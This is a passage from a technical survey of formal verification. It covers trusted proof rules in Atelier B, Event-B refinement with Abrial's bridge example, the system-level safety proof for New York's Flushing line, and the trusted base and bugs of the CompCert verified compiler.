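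Proof rules need more care than refinement rules. When Atelier B cannot complete a proof, a user can add a mathematical rule, such as a fact about sets, for the prover to apply. A false rule can make a false obligation look proved, and no later step would catch the error. According to Lecomte, Météor needed 1,400 added rules and Roissy 290. At Roissy, a second prover validated 243 rules automatically, engineers validated 27 with partial help from tools, and they checked the last 20 by hand. CLEARSY describes another train-pilot project with 3,000 added rules, of which about 450 (15%) needed a manual proof.

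The rules that come with Atelier B also belong to the trusted base. Bergeron and Trélat (2026), in *BARReL*, found an invalid one in the 24.04.2 Community Edition. From

$$a\notin\mathcal P(X)\cup\{y\},$$

where $\mathcal P(X)$ is the set of all subsets of $X$, the rule concludes that $a$ has a member that is neither in $X$ nor equal to $y$. Now let $a=\{\varnothing\}$ and $y=\varnothing$, and let $X$ contain all non-empty sets of integers. The premise is true, because $a$ is neither a subset of $X$ nor empty. But the only member of $a$ is $\varnothing$, which is equal to $y$, so the conclusion is false. With this instance, a short script in Atelier B derives a contradiction and closes whatever goal the user is trying to prove.

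They also got Atelier B to accept that some integer is not an integer, by giving as an example the minimum of the empty set, which does not exist. Atelier B generates checks that expressions in the model are well defined, but not for expressions that a user types in during a proof, and its manual warns of this for the command in question. Bergeron and Trélat built both examples on purpose, so the examples are not evidence that any railway proof is wrong. They do show that acceptance by Atelier B is a weaker guarantee than a proof verified by a small independent checker.

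Translation into Ada was another unproved step. Siemens translated the B code twice, by separate routes, and checked the result with a tool. This protects against an error in one translator, but both could still be based on the same misunderstanding of the B language. The Ada code then needs a compiler, and even verified compilers have had bugs in their unproved parts.

The lowest level of the model consists of basic machines, which have a B specification but no B implementation. They connect the proved code to conventional software, for example to read an input message. The proof assumes that this software behaves as specified, and the engineers relied on integration tests to check that it does. The proof also assumes that the data in the configuration database is correct, such as which block of track follows which. If that data is wrong, the program can behave incorrectly even though its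 code meets the specification.

Proofs about B models cannot rule out random faults in the processor that runs the code. To guard against these, Siemens ran the Roissy code on Digisafe, which it describes in its slides as a safe single-processor system. Digisafe is a type of coded processor, which stores each value with an arithmetic check code. A hardware fault will very probably make the value and its code inconsistent, and the system can then stop the trains.

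### Proof automation since Météor

Train control software has grown since 1998. Burdy and colleagues describe a controller with 500,000 lines of B and 160,000 proof obligations. The obligations had about 2,000 hypotheses each on average, and some had more than 4,000. Most of these hypotheses were irrelevant to the goal. For example, if a component uses one constant from another component, the obligation includes the properties of every constant declared there, and each new refinement inherits the context of all the earlier ones. Burdy and colleagues built an interface that lets users select the relevant hypotheses and send the smaller problem to several provers.

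Many of these provers are SMT solvers, which search for values that would make a formula true and can therefore prove that a claim has no counterexample. CLEARSY (2025) reported that such techniques raised the share of automatic proofs from 74% to 87% of 681,285 obligations, leaving about 89,000 for people to prove instead of about 177,000. The company aims to pass 90% by March 2027. These percentages are lower than the one for Météor, but the obligations are different, so the comparison is a poor measure of progress.

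Using an outside solver means also trusting the solver and the program that translates B formulas for it. Burdy and colleagues point out that Atelier B's older provers had been certified and that certifying new ones is expensive. They suggest having a solver output its proof so a certified prover can replay it. Trélat works on the translation. His encoding represents a set as a function that returns true for its members and false for everything else. According to its entry in Reservoir, an index of packages for the proof assistant Lean, his tool BEer comes with a proof that the encoding is correct.

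BARReL, described by Bergeron and Trélat, sends the proof obligations that Atelier B generates to Lean. Lean's small kernel checks every proof, including the proof of any rule that a user adds, and a user cannot mention the minimum of a set without proving that it exists. Bergeron and Trélat tried BARReL and Atelier B on a six-component development in which connected devices elect a leader. BARReL automatically proved all 31 of its goals about whether expressions were well defined, but Atelier B left fewer obligations overall for a person to prove. BARReL's users must also learn Lean, and must still trust Atelier B to generate the right obligations and BARReL to translate them faithfully.

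## Railway systems modelled with their surroundings in Event-B

The B proofs for line 14 started from a specification of the software, so they could not show that software meeting the specification would keep trains apart. To prove that trains don't collide, a model has to include the trains, the track, the brakes and anything drivers do that affects safety. Event-B, which grew out of the B method, is meant for modelling whole systems like this.

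In *Event-B and Rodin*, Butler, Salehi Fathabadi and Silva explain how B and Event-B differ. A B operation runs when another part of the program calls it, and the caller must ensure that its precondition holds. An Event-B event has no caller, only a guard, which is a condition that must be true for the event to occur. When several events have true guards, any one of them may happen next. In their metro example, they first model the trains, track and communications together and prove properties of the whole. They then split the model into three components that engineers can refine separately.

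The same guard notation therefore expresses an instruction to the programmer when the software performs the event, and an assumption about how drivers behave when a driver performs it.

### The proof obligations

Suppose an abstract machine has variables $v$ and invariant $I$, and a refined machine replaces $v$ with $w$. The gluing invariant $J$ connects them. An abstract event has guard $G(v)$ and action $Q(v,v')$, where $v'$ stands for the values afterwards. The refined event has guard $H(w)$ and action $R(w,w')$. Leaving out event parameters, the condition in Hoang (2013), in *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method*, is

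$$I(v)\land J(v,w)\land H(w)\land R(w,w')\;\Rightarrow\;\exists v'.\;G(v)\land Q(v,v')\land J(v',w').$$

This is again the step condition for a simulation. To make it easier to prove, the engineer supplies a witness $W$, a formula that specifies which $v'$ to use. The condition then splits into smaller obligations. In the table, $K$ stands for $I(v)\land J(v,w)\land H(w)$.

| Obligation | Formula |
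|---|---|
| The abstract event preserves the invariant | $I(v)\land G(v)\land Q(v,v')\Rightarrow I(v')$ |
| Guard strengthening | $K\Rightarrow G(v)$ |
| Simulation of the action | $K\land R(w,w')\land W\Rightarrow Q(v,v')$ |
| The refined event preserves the gluing invariant | $K\land R(w,w')\land W\Rightarrow J(v',w')$ |
| A new event decreases the variant | $K\land R(w,w')\Rightarrow V(w')<V(w)$ |

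Guard strengthening means that the refined event can occur only when the abstract one could. The last row concerns new events, which a refinement can introduce in Event-B but not in classical B. A new event must leave the abstract variables unchanged. The engineer also finds a variant $V$, a natural number that every new event decreases, so that new events cannot run forever and prevent the old ones from occurring.

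### Cars on a bridge

Abrial's textbook example is a bridge between the mainland and an island. At most $d$ cars may be on the bridge and island together. The abstract machine only counts them, with a variable $n$ and the invariant $n\le d$. A car may enter when $n<d$, which raises $n$ by 1, and may leave when $n>0$.

The refinement adds that the bridge has a single lane. It replaces $n$ with counts of the cars going out ($a$), on the island ($b$) and coming back ($c$), so the gluing invariant is $n=a+b+c$. Another invariant, that $a=0$ or $c=0$, prevents cars from meeting head-on.

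| Event | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the bridge from the mainland | $a+b<d$ and $c=0$ | $a$ rises by 1 |
| Reach the island (new) | $a>0$ | $a$ falls by 1, $b$ rises by 1 |
| Leave the island (new) | $b>0$ and $a=0$ | $b$ falls by 1, $c$ rises by 1 |
| Reach the mainland | $c>0$ | $c$ falls by 1 |

Suppose the designer forgets the condition $c=0$ on entry. Guard strengthening then requires

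$$n=a+b+c\;\land\;a+b<d\;\Rightarrow\;n<d,$$

which is false when $d=2$, $a=0$, $b=1$ and $c=1$. The refined guard holds because $a+b=1$, but there are already two cars in the system, so the abstract machine would not let another in. The formula fails because $c$ counts towards $n$ but is missing from the guard, so the designer knows where to look.

The designer might try $a+b+c<d$ instead. This satisfies guard strengthening. But if $d=3$ and the cars are in the same places, a car can enter the bridge while another is driving towards it, so the obligation to preserve the one-way rule fails. Restoring $c=0$ fixes both problems.

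The witness for the action is $n'=a'+b'+c'$. Entering raises $a$, and therefore $n$, by 1, as the abstract event does. The two new events move a car without changing the total. A suitable variant is $2a+b$. It falls by 1 when a car reaches the island, since $2(a-1)+(b+1)=2a+b-1$, and by 1 when a car leaves it.

All these obligations would still hold if the guards were so strong that nothing could ever move. Hoang rules this out with a further obligation, that some event is always possible. On the bridge, the last three guards are all false only when there are no cars, and then a car can enter only if $d>0$. The proof therefore needs $d>0$ as an axiom, which the description of the bridge left out.

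Drivers can't count the cars on the island, so a later refinement has to add sensors and a traffic light. The entry guard becomes the condition that the light is green, and the proof now relies on the assumption that drivers stop at red.

### Working with failed proofs

Rodin, the main free tool for Event-B, generates proof obligations and tries to prove them while the engineer is still writing the model. Abrial, Butler and colleagues (2009) demonstrate it in *Rodin* on a system that records who is inside a building. Their first version of the event for entering added a person to the set of people inside but did not remove them from the set of people outside. Rodin could not prove that the two sets stayed disjoint, and the unproved formula pointed to the missing action. After this repair and one other, Rodin automatically proved all 14 obligations of the abstract model. An unproved obligation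 may also be true but too hard for the automatic prover, so the engineer has to work out whether the model is wrong.

Rezazadeh, Evans and Butler, in *Redevelopment of an Industrial Case Study Using Event-B and Rodin*, tried the method on CDIS, a larger system that shows airport and flight information to air traffic controllers in London. Its developers had written a formal specification of about 1,200 pages in 1992 but had proved nothing about it. Rezazadeh and colleagues rebuilt a subset of it, starting from an abstract model of just under four pages and adding features in six refinements. Each step produced fewer than about 20 proof obligations, all of which they proved in Rodin. The whole chain therefore had no more than about 140, far fewer than for Météor, but it covered only part of CDIS and the refinements ended well before the level of code.

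The original CDIS specification updated every controller's screen at the same instant. In the real system, information takes time to travel, so two screens can briefly differ. The design allowed behaviours that the specification forbade, so it was not a refinement in the usual sense. Rezazadeh and colleagues had to write a new abstract model that keeps a history of changes, so that different screens can show the data as it stood at different times.

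### The proof for New York's Flushing line

Line 7 of the New York subway, the Flushing line, has a control system from Thales in which computers on the trains and beside the track exchange messages by radio. Drivers remain on board, and a separate system called the interlocking operates the switches and signals. CLEARSY proved the safety of the combined design between November 2010 and December 2012, using Event-B and Atelier B. The work took several person-years, according to *Using Formal Proof and B Method at System Level* (Sabatier, 2016).

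Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, set out the main property. At every moment it must be possible to give each train a protection zone such that:

- the train is entirely inside its zone, and its own brakes would keep it there if the zone did not change;
- the zone contains only locked switches and no obstacle other than the train;
- no two zones overlap.

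The braking condition matters because a train should not count as safe if it stays in its zone only by running into the one ahead. Speeding can derail a train, and the braking argument depends on speed, so the team also proved that computer-controlled trains do not exceed their speed limits.

For a train under computer control, the zone starts just behind the train's rear, in case it rolls back a little, and ends at the travel limit its on-board computer has accepted. For many manually driven trains, the zone ends at the furthest point the train could reach after passing a trip stop, a trackside device that applies a train's brakes if it passes a red signal.

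The proof shows that the zones have the required properties at the start and that every permitted change preserves them. Giving up track behind a train is fairly easy to justify. Pulling back the front of a zone is harder to justify because the train may already be too close to the new limit to stop before it. The interlocking may therefore pull the front back only if the train is known to stay within the new limit, or once enough time or distance has passed for even the slowest stop to finish.

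Sabatier and Burdy call everything the proof uses without proving it an assumption, including the laws of physics.

| Subject | Example of an assumption |
|---|---|
| Brakes | The emergency brakes always provide a guaranteed minimum force. |
| Wheel sensors | The two axles that measure motion never slip at the same time. |
| Train detection | No track circuit reports an occupied section as free. |
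| Data | The gradients in the database match the track within set limits. |
| Communication | Nobody forges a message. |
| Drivers | After restarting a failed train manually, the driver proceeds by sight to the next signal. |

### How the engineers checked the assumptions

The main product of the project was a "book of assumptions", five documents in plain English with no variable names from the B models. For each assumption, the book explains the terms, names the kind of specialist who can judge whether it is true, describes how to derive tests and gives an example of what could happen if it were false. Sabatier considers an assumption well worded if, in any possible scenario, people can tell whether it holds. He also recommends looking for a realistic accident that could happen without the assumption. If nobody can find one, the proof may not need it.

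About half the effort went into working out the argument in ordinary language with the system's designers. The CLEARSY team invented scenarios that might end in a collision and asked why each was impossible. The two teams and the transit authority held teleconferences for about four hours every two weeks. The B models and proofs took a third of the effort, and writing and proofreading took the remaining sixth.

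Sabatier and Burdy illustrate the checking with an ordinary signal at position $F$, just before a switch. Controllers may cancel a train's route and then move the switch. If the train has already passed a point $Z_a$, the system first keeps the switch locked for a time $T$. The driver can see the signal from $Z_v$ onwards and, on seeing red, stops within distance $D_s$ and time $T_s$. The switch should be safe if

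$$F-Z_a>D_s,\qquad F-Z_v>D_s,\qquad T>T_s.$$

A train that has not yet reached both points when the route is cancelled has room to stop before the signal. Any other train stops within $T_s$, while the switch is still locked. If it has passed the signal by then, the track equipment detects it and keeps the switch locked.

This argument assumes that the driver can see the signal until the front of the train reaches $F$, and that detection starts at the same point. In reality the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before $F$, and detection starts slightly after it. If a train is standing in this gap, its driver can't see the red light, and the equipment that should keep the switch locked can't detect the train. The system could then unlock the switch just before the train sets off. Engineers therefore have to put the start of detection very close to the signal.

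An assumption can also fail in cases that experts decide to ignore. One candidate assumption was that an axle with brakes but no motor cannot turn faster than the train is moving. This fails if the axle is already turning fast on a slippery rail and the train slows sharply, but specialists judged that case unrealistic.

Formalising the argument revealed further problems. Sabatier reports that every argument his teams wrote in ordinary language changed when they turned it into B. One fault in a braking function appeared only in the final proofs. If a train rolled backwards briefly before its motors had fully cut out, the calculation of its stopping distance could be wrong. The gradients on the real track probably ruled this out, but nobody had checked.

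### The limits and cost of a system-level proof

The Flushing proof covers algorithms in considerable detail, including how the trains filter their speed measurements, but not the software code or the relay circuits inside the interlocking. Connecting the proof to the code takes work, because the proof describes a train's position with one number while the software probably uses a track segment and a distance along it. B development like that used for line 14 could close this gap, but someone would still have to show that the software specification provides what the system proof assumes.

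The team had to decide how much to model and how much to assume. For the signal example, they could assume that the interlocking waits for time $T$, or model the relays and assume only that electricians wired them according to a particular diagram. Sabatier and Burdy point out that an assumption about wiring is easier to check, but proving the delay from the diagram takes more work. The extra proof might also reveal an error in the relays.

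Equipment can fail even if the design is correct. The usual target for a serious train collision is less than one in $10^9$ hours, or about 114,000 years, so a few decades without an accident are little evidence that a system meets it. Sabatier and Burdy say that each assumption must fail no more often than the target rate. This may not be enough, because if there are 100 assumptions and each fails at a rate just below $10^{-9}$ per hour, adding the rates only guarantees a total below $10^{-7}$ per hour. Engineers still need a separate analysis of failures and their probabilities.

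Later projects could reuse some of the work. A proof for New York's common interface standard, which lets equipment from different suppliers work together, took less than half the effort of the Flushing proof. CLEARSY has since applied the approach in Paris and on the Marseille–Ventimiglia railway. Its *A world first* (2025) announced that Atelier B had been certified for system-level proofs at the highest railway safety level. Sabatier, whose employer sells such proofs, believes that they are affordable for any large system.

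Use outside railways has been more tentative. In DEPLOY, a four-year European project that ended in 2012, Bosch modelled a cruise control and Space Systems Finland modelled part of the BepiColombo space probe, according to the Event-B wiki's *Industrial Projects*. Companies could also try the tools with training and advice from the project. But the project's survey of Rodin users, which drew more than 200 replies, found that the typical user was an academic doing research (Lecomte, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2012, *D15.5 Final Dissemination/Exploitation Report*).

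### Whether an explicit list is a gain

Listing assumptions lets people check them, and check them again when the system changes, though a false assumption is just as dangerous once it is written down. A list is especially useful when several companies build one railway. Sabatier observes that each company prefers to stay within its own expertise, so a problem that depends on two companies' systems can go unnoticed until the systems are connected. The gap around the signal is one such problem, since it involves both what drivers can see and where the track circuits begin.

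A list of assumptions can also give false confidence, because the proof ensures only that the list is sufficient within the model, and the modeller decides what can happen there. If a ferry started bringing cars to Abrial's island, the number of cars could exceed $d$ even though every obligation for the bridge had been proved. No failed proof would reveal the missing assumption that there is no ferry, because the model has no event in which a ferry arrives. The assumptions can even contradict each other, which makes every obligation provable, including false ones.

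These are reasons to have people who know the railway examine the model as well as the list, and they are stronger when the assumptions are implicit. An explicit list also makes it easier to spot weak assumptions and design around them. For example, it would be unwise to assume that every driver stops at every red signal. Where the Flushing proof relies on a trip stop, it assumes only that the device works and that the train can stop in the space beyond it, and engineers can test both.

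## CompCert and the bugs found at the edges of verified compilers

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into processor instructions. If it makes a mistake, the processor may do something the source program never would, and a proof about the source no longer applies to the code that runs. The engineers of line 14 guarded against translation errors by translating their B code twice. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at INRIA, a French research institute, instead wrote a C compiler, CompCert, with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program specifies.

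Ordinary compilers still make such mistakes regularly. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) lists 124 miscompilations, or wrong translations of valid programs, in LLVM, the shared machinery behind Clang and the Rust compiler. LLVM's developers fixed them between July 2024 and September 2026, almost five a month. The paper is about zkVMs, which produce a cryptographic proof that a compiled program ran correctly. That proof is of little use if the compiler has changed what the program means.

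### The theorem and its conditions

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, describes a program by its observable behaviours, which are the sequences of inputs and outputs it can produce. Write $p\Downarrow b$ if program $p$ is well defined and can behave as $b$. CompCert's theorem is that if it successfully compiles $p$ into $c$, then

$$(\exists b.\ p\Downarrow b)\;\Rightarrow\;(\exists b.\ c\Downarrow b)\;\land\;(\forall b.\ c\Downarrow b\Rightarrow p\Downarrow b).$$

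If the source program is well defined, the compiled code is too, and it does only what the source allows. The compiled code is the detailed model here, and it refines the source program.

The theorem allows the compiled code to have fewer behaviours than the source, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In the expression f() + g(), for example, either function may run first. If each prints a different letter, the source allows two outputs and the compiled code produces one of them.

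The condition on the left excludes undefined behaviour. The C standard places no requirements on a program that does certain things, such as reading past the end of an array. If any possible run of $p$ does one of these things, $p$ counts as having no behaviour, and the theorem gives no guarantee about $c$. Many security holes in C programs are errors of this kind, and someone has to show separately that the source is free of them.

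Excluding these programs also lets the compiler optimise more. Suppose a program divides by zero and never uses the result. An optimiser that deletes unused calculations removes the division, so the compiled code runs normally even though the source had no defined meaning. A theorem that required identical behaviour would rule out this optimisation.

The other condition is that compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. Leroy leaves it to testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile. Since $b$ records only inputs and outputs, the theorem also doesn't cover how long the compiled code takes or what it leaves behind in memory.

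If an engineer proves that every behaviour of the source program meets a specification, CompCert's theorem implies that the compiled code meets it too. Leroy considers a weaker theorem that would preserve only the application's specification. If the specification were "print a prime number", the source could print 7 and the compiled code 11. The weaker theorem would allow more optimisations, but the compiler proof might have to be redone whenever the specification changed.

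### Proving one pass at a time

CompCert translates a program in a series of passes. The part Leroy described in 2009 translates Cminor, a simple relative of C, into assembly code for the PowerPC processor through six intermediate languages. Each language has a formal semantics that defines every program as a transition system.

For each pass, the proof relates states $s$ of the program before the pass to states $t$ of the program after it. Suppose $s\sim t$ and the earlier program steps from $s$ to $s'$, producing inputs and outputs $e$, which may be empty. The proof must then establish one of the following:

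- The later program can go from $t$ to some $t'$ in one or more steps, producing the same $e$, and $s'\sim t'$.
- $e$ is empty, the later program stays at $t$, $s'\sim t$, and $m(s')<m(s)$.

Here $m$ is a measure, which assigns a natural number to each state and serves the same purpose as the variant in Event-B. Writers call this condition a simulation diagram because they draw it as a square with the four states at its corners.

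For example, a pass that deletes instructions that do nothing turns "skip; skip; print 7" into "print 7". The two skips match no step of the new program. Here $m$ is the number of skips before the next real instruction, so it falls from 2 to 1 to 0. Then both programs print 7 together.

Suppose the source has an endless loop containing only a skip, with "print 7" after the loop, so it never prints anything. A faulty pass might delete the loop, so that the new program prints 7 at once. Without the measure, this pass would satisfy the diagram, because the new program could stay where it is while the source goes round the loop. The measure rules this out because each trip round the loop returns to the same state, so $m$ would have to be smaller than itself.

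These diagrams run from source to compiled code and show that the compiled code can do whatever the source does, which compiler writers call a forward simulation. Refinement needs the converse, that the source can do whatever the compiled code does. Proving this directly is usually harder because one source step often becomes several machine steps, and the proof has to account for the states in between.

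Leroy avoids this work because the target language is deterministic, so compiled code has only one behaviour for given inputs. If the source has behaviour $b$, the diagrams show that the compiled code has $b$ too. Since $b$ is the compiled code's only behaviour, the source allows everything the compiled code does. This argument relies on the target being single-threaded machine code, because code with several threads could have many behaviours, and the diagrams would not show that the source allows all of them.

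The argument also requires the source language to be deterministic. Cminor meets this requirement. C does not, because it leaves open choices such as the order in which f and g are evaluated, so the pass that fixes the order needs a direct proof in the other direction. After that, the passes chain together like the models of the water tank. All the proofs are written in one proof assistant, Coq (now called Rocq), so adjacent passes use exactly the same definition of the language between them.

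The proof is much longer than the compiler. Donaldson (2026), in an essay on his career, cites a total of 42,000 lines of Coq for CompCert. About 6,000 are the compiler and 4,000 define the languages, leaving about 32,000 for the proof. By the time of Leroy's article, his group had been working on CompCert for four years.

### Checking the answer instead of the routine

Some parts of a compiler, such as register allocation, are hard to prove correct but produce answers that are easy to check. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, and the allocator decides which register holds each variable. Two variables can share a register only if neither overwrites a value of the other that the program still needs. Finding a good allocation requires a difficult search, but checking a given one is fairly simple.

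CompCert therefore runs an unverified allocator and checks the result with a validator, a program that compares $p$ with $c$. Leroy proves that this gives the same guarantee as a verified allocator, provided the validator has been proved to accept $c$ only if it refines $p$. If the compiler outputs $c$ only when the validator accepts it, then everything it outputs is correct, whatever the unverified part does. However, a validator must sometimes reject correct code, because no program can decide in every case whether one program refines another.

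Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, reports an allocator bug that such a check caught. His compiler, Axon, has a verified core written in Lean, and an AI coding agent wrote all of it under his supervision. The allocator let a variable share a register with any other if the program never read its value again. That is wrong when the program still assigns to the variable, as in this example:

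| Source | Result if a and b share register r1 |
|---|---|
| a = 1 | r1 = 1 |
| b = 2 | r1 = 2 |
| print a | print r1 |

Nothing reads b, so the allocator could put it in the same register as a. The source program prints 1, but the new one prints 2. Axon's verified checker rejected the change, and the compiler continued without it.

Each optimisation in Axon produces a certificate along with the new program. For every step of the new program, the certificate lists the matching steps of the old one and equations between their variables. The certificate is a simulation relation written out for a single program, and the checker tests 31 conditions on it.

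### Csmith

The largest early test of CompCert came from outside the project. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each print a checksum of their global variables before exiting. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the checksums. If the checksums from two compilers differ, at least one of the compilers is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggests which.

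This works only if every test program has a single correct output. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which f and g are called, and any of them could make two correct compilers disagree. Csmith avoids some of them by never generating the constructs that cause them. For others, it analyses the program while generating it, for example by tracking where each pointer may point, or adds runtime checks, such as an overflow test before an addition.

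In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 were in GCC, the standard compiler on Linux. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until the bug is fixed.

The most common cause was a valid optimisation with a wrong safety check. For example, a compiler may shorten "x equals $c_1$ or x is less than $c_2$" to "x is less than $c_2$" if $c_1<c_2$. LLVM applied this to "x equals 0 or x is less than −3" because its check compared the constants as unsigned numbers. Read as unsigned, −3 becomes a large positive number, so $0<-3$ appeared to hold. The shortened expression is false when x is 0, although the original is true. In a verified pass, this mistake would make the simulation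 diagram impossible to prove.

CompCert had bugs too, six of which silently produced wrong code. All six were in the front end, before the point where the proof began. One concerned the comparison −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the answer should be 1, but CompCert 1.6 gave 0 because it made the comparison unsigned instead of signed, which turned −1 into the largest possible value. Partly in response, Leroy extended the verified part of CompCert to cover conversions between integer types, where this bug had occurred.

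Two other bugs involved an instruction that reserves memory for a function. CompCert gave the instruction an offset of −44,432, but its 16-bit offset field cannot hold a number below −32,768. CompCert's model of the PowerPC had no such limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. The assembler, which turns assembly text into machine code, rejected it.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the optimisations are, although they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. They used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 they could find no wrong-code bugs in any part of the development version. At the time, Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or function pointers, so the result doesn't cover programs that use them.

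Later tests of two newer CompCert versions, using a million random programs each, also found no miscompilations. GCC and Clang did almost as well with optimisations turned off, producing one wrong result between them. Verification therefore helps most when users want code that is both correct and reasonably fast. Csmith also found cases where a newer CompCert version stopped with an internal error, which the theorem permits.

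### Where CompCert's proof begins and ends

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, David Monniaux and Sylvain Boulmé examine the parts of CompCert that the proof leaves out. Preprocessing first fills in the macros and included files in the C source. An unverified pre-parser then works out which names stand for types, and a verified parser builds a syntax tree. Next, an unverified step called elaboration simplifies the tree and attaches a type to each expression. The main proof starts after elaboration, with a formal semantics of C written by hand from the English text of the standard.

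At the output end, CompCert's proof stops at a data structure that represents assembly instructions. Unverified code expands some of these instructions into several real ones and prints the result as text. An ordinary assembler and linker turn this text into an executable file, which has to work with libraries built by other compilers.

Before CompCert can run, Coq's extractor converts its Coq code into OCaml, a conventional programming language, and the OCaml compiler translates the result. The trusted base therefore also includes the extractor, the OCaml compiler and some handwritten OCaml.

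A bug in elaboration made an array too small. In the test program, a global array t has three one-byte elements. One line in the main function declares a new t with four elements and then an array s of size sizeof(t). Under the C standard, the new t is already in scope when the compiler reaches s, so s should have size 4. But CompCert looked up the global t and gave s size 3.

The verified passes then correctly translated a program in which s has three bytes. The C standard allows the programmer to store something in the fourth byte, but in the tree after elaboration, that store writes past the end of an array. This is undefined behaviour, so the theorem doesn't apply to the program the compiler received. The developers fixed the unverified code, but the proof still starts after it. Verifying elaboration would require formal rules for the scope of names, and whoever wrote them could misread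 the standard in the same way.

The table lists this bug with others from Yang and colleagues and from Monniaux and Boulmé.

| Boundary | Bug | Effect | Did a larger proof remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Signed comparison treated as unsigned | Silent wrong code | Yes, by covering integer conversions |
| Elaboration | Array s has size 3 instead of 4 | Silent wrong code | No, the developers corrected the code |
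| Printing | Operands of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order | Wrong instruction | No, the developers corrected the code |
| Expansion | Memory copy mishandles shared registers on four processors | Silent wrong code | No, the developers corrected the code |
| Processor model | Offset too large for its field | Assembler rejects the code | No, and a similar fault later appeared on another processor |

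Most of the bugs were in the last stage, where CompCert expands and prints instructions. That code has one case for each instruction, and programmers rarely use some of those instructions. In CompCert-KVX, a version of CompCert for a different processor, the printer wrote "and" instead of "nand". The compiler selects "nand" only for an unusual combination of operations, and random testing exposed the error. An assembler cannot catch this mistake because "and" is also a valid instruction.

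Extraction has caused no known miscompilation, though it could. A Coq function always returns the same result for the same input, but an OCaml function may not. For example, if an OCaml function returns the number of times it has been called, one can prove in Coq that two calls give equal results, yet the results differ when the program runs. CompCert treats its register allocator as a Coq function, but the allocator is written in OCaml and uses some global variables. This could cause harm only if CompCert ran the allocator twice on the same input and went wrong because the results differed, which Monniaux and Boulmé consider unlikely. They observe that academic researchers focus heavily on eliminating extraction and its axioms, while the known bugs are in places that ordinary systematic testing could cover.

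Extending a proof to more of a compiler can also turn an implementation problem into a modelling problem. CompCert used to handle bit-fields, which pack several small values into one word, by rewriting them in an unverified step. Its developers later moved bit-fields into the verified part. But the formal semantics treats an uninitialised word as a single undefined value, so if a program writes one bit-field in such a word and reads it back, the result is still undefined. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no pass that produces wrong code as a result. Correcting the semantics would require a memory model that tracks individual bits.

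### Errors in the processor model

Perhaps the most instructive errors in CompCert's models are some that had no effect on any compiled program. Several of its assembly instructions are shorthand for longer sequences, which may need extra registers to hold temporary results. The processor model lists the registers each shorthand instruction overwrites, but some of these lists were incomplete for three processor families.

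The compiler happened not to keep lasting values in the missing registers, so its output was correct. Adding a common optimisation could have made it wrong. When a program calls a function, the processor puts the return address in a register, and a function that calls no others can leave it there instead of saving it to memory. But some of the shorthand instructions used that register for temporary results, and the model did not list it. An optimised function containing one of these instructions would return to the wrong place, even though the developer could have proved the optimisation correct.

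A similar error concerned an instruction on the KVX processor that reads memory speculatively. According to the manual, it returns 0 if the address is invalid. The model followed the manual but used CompCert's definition of an invalid address, which includes any address just past the end of an array. The processor checks only whether the address belongs to a page of memory that the program may use, so it usually returns whatever data is stored just past the end of the array. The developers changed the model to make the result undefined, which is safe because a proof can then assume nothing about it.

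This is the same error as the one with the water tank's inlet. The fix in both CompCert cases was to make the model more permissive, so that it covers the machine's actual behaviour.

The lowest model also includes agreements between compilers. When a 64-bit register holds a 32-bit number, the platform's calling conventions determine whether the upper half contains zeros, copies of the sign bit or arbitrary bits. If code compiled by CompCert relies on zeros there and a function from another compiler leaves something else, the program can go wrong. CompCert's manual describes the known differences, but people found them by reading, without a formal model of the other compilers.

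### Extending the proof

Several projects have reduced what CompCert's proof leaves unchecked. The proof originally covered only programs compiled as a single unit, but since version 2.7 it has also covered files that CompCert compiles separately and then links. *CompCertM* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to C programs linked with handwritten assembly. Other researchers have verified an assembler for one family of processors. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, also offers a tool that compares the final machine code with CompCert's assembly. The developers of seL4 check GCC's output against their kernel's source instead of using CompCert, because CompCert's interpretation of C might differ from the one in their own proofs.

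CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, generates machine code directly, so it doesn't need a separate assembler. In *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, Tan, Myreen and colleagues carried out the whole development in the proof assistant HOL4. Members of the project later connected the compiler's proof to a proof about a small processor. The lowest model in that chain describes a circuit in a hardware language, so the proofs don't cover the tools that turn the description into a chip, or the chip itself.

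Generating machine code directly from a proof assistant shortens the list of trusted tools, but Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that it is always safer than going through OCaml. A compiler writer has to model each instruction and calling convention correctly, and heavy use is a good way to find mistakes. The OCaml compiler has many more users than a code generator built for a few verified projects. CakeML has had one of the same bugs as CompCert, putting numbers too large for their field into instructions for the MIPS-64 processor.

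Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether each program meets its specification. The proof covers only the source code, which an ordinary unverified compiler then translates. Donaldson, who has taken part in testing Dafny with random programs, warns that bugs in this compiler are especially hard to notice. The source is correct and the verifier has accepted it, so neither a code review nor another proof attempt will reveal the fault. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) describes a way to compile Dafny through CakeML, which would replace most of the unverified route with a verified one. The translation from Dafny to CakeML would then be the step that most needs a proof.

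It is unclear how much harm such bugs do in practice. Donaldson thinks formal methods tools deserve thorough testing but is not fully convinced that their bugs pose a serious danger. A miscompilation does harm only if it affects a program that someone uses and the program's own tests miss the effect.

### Testing a verified compiler piece by piece

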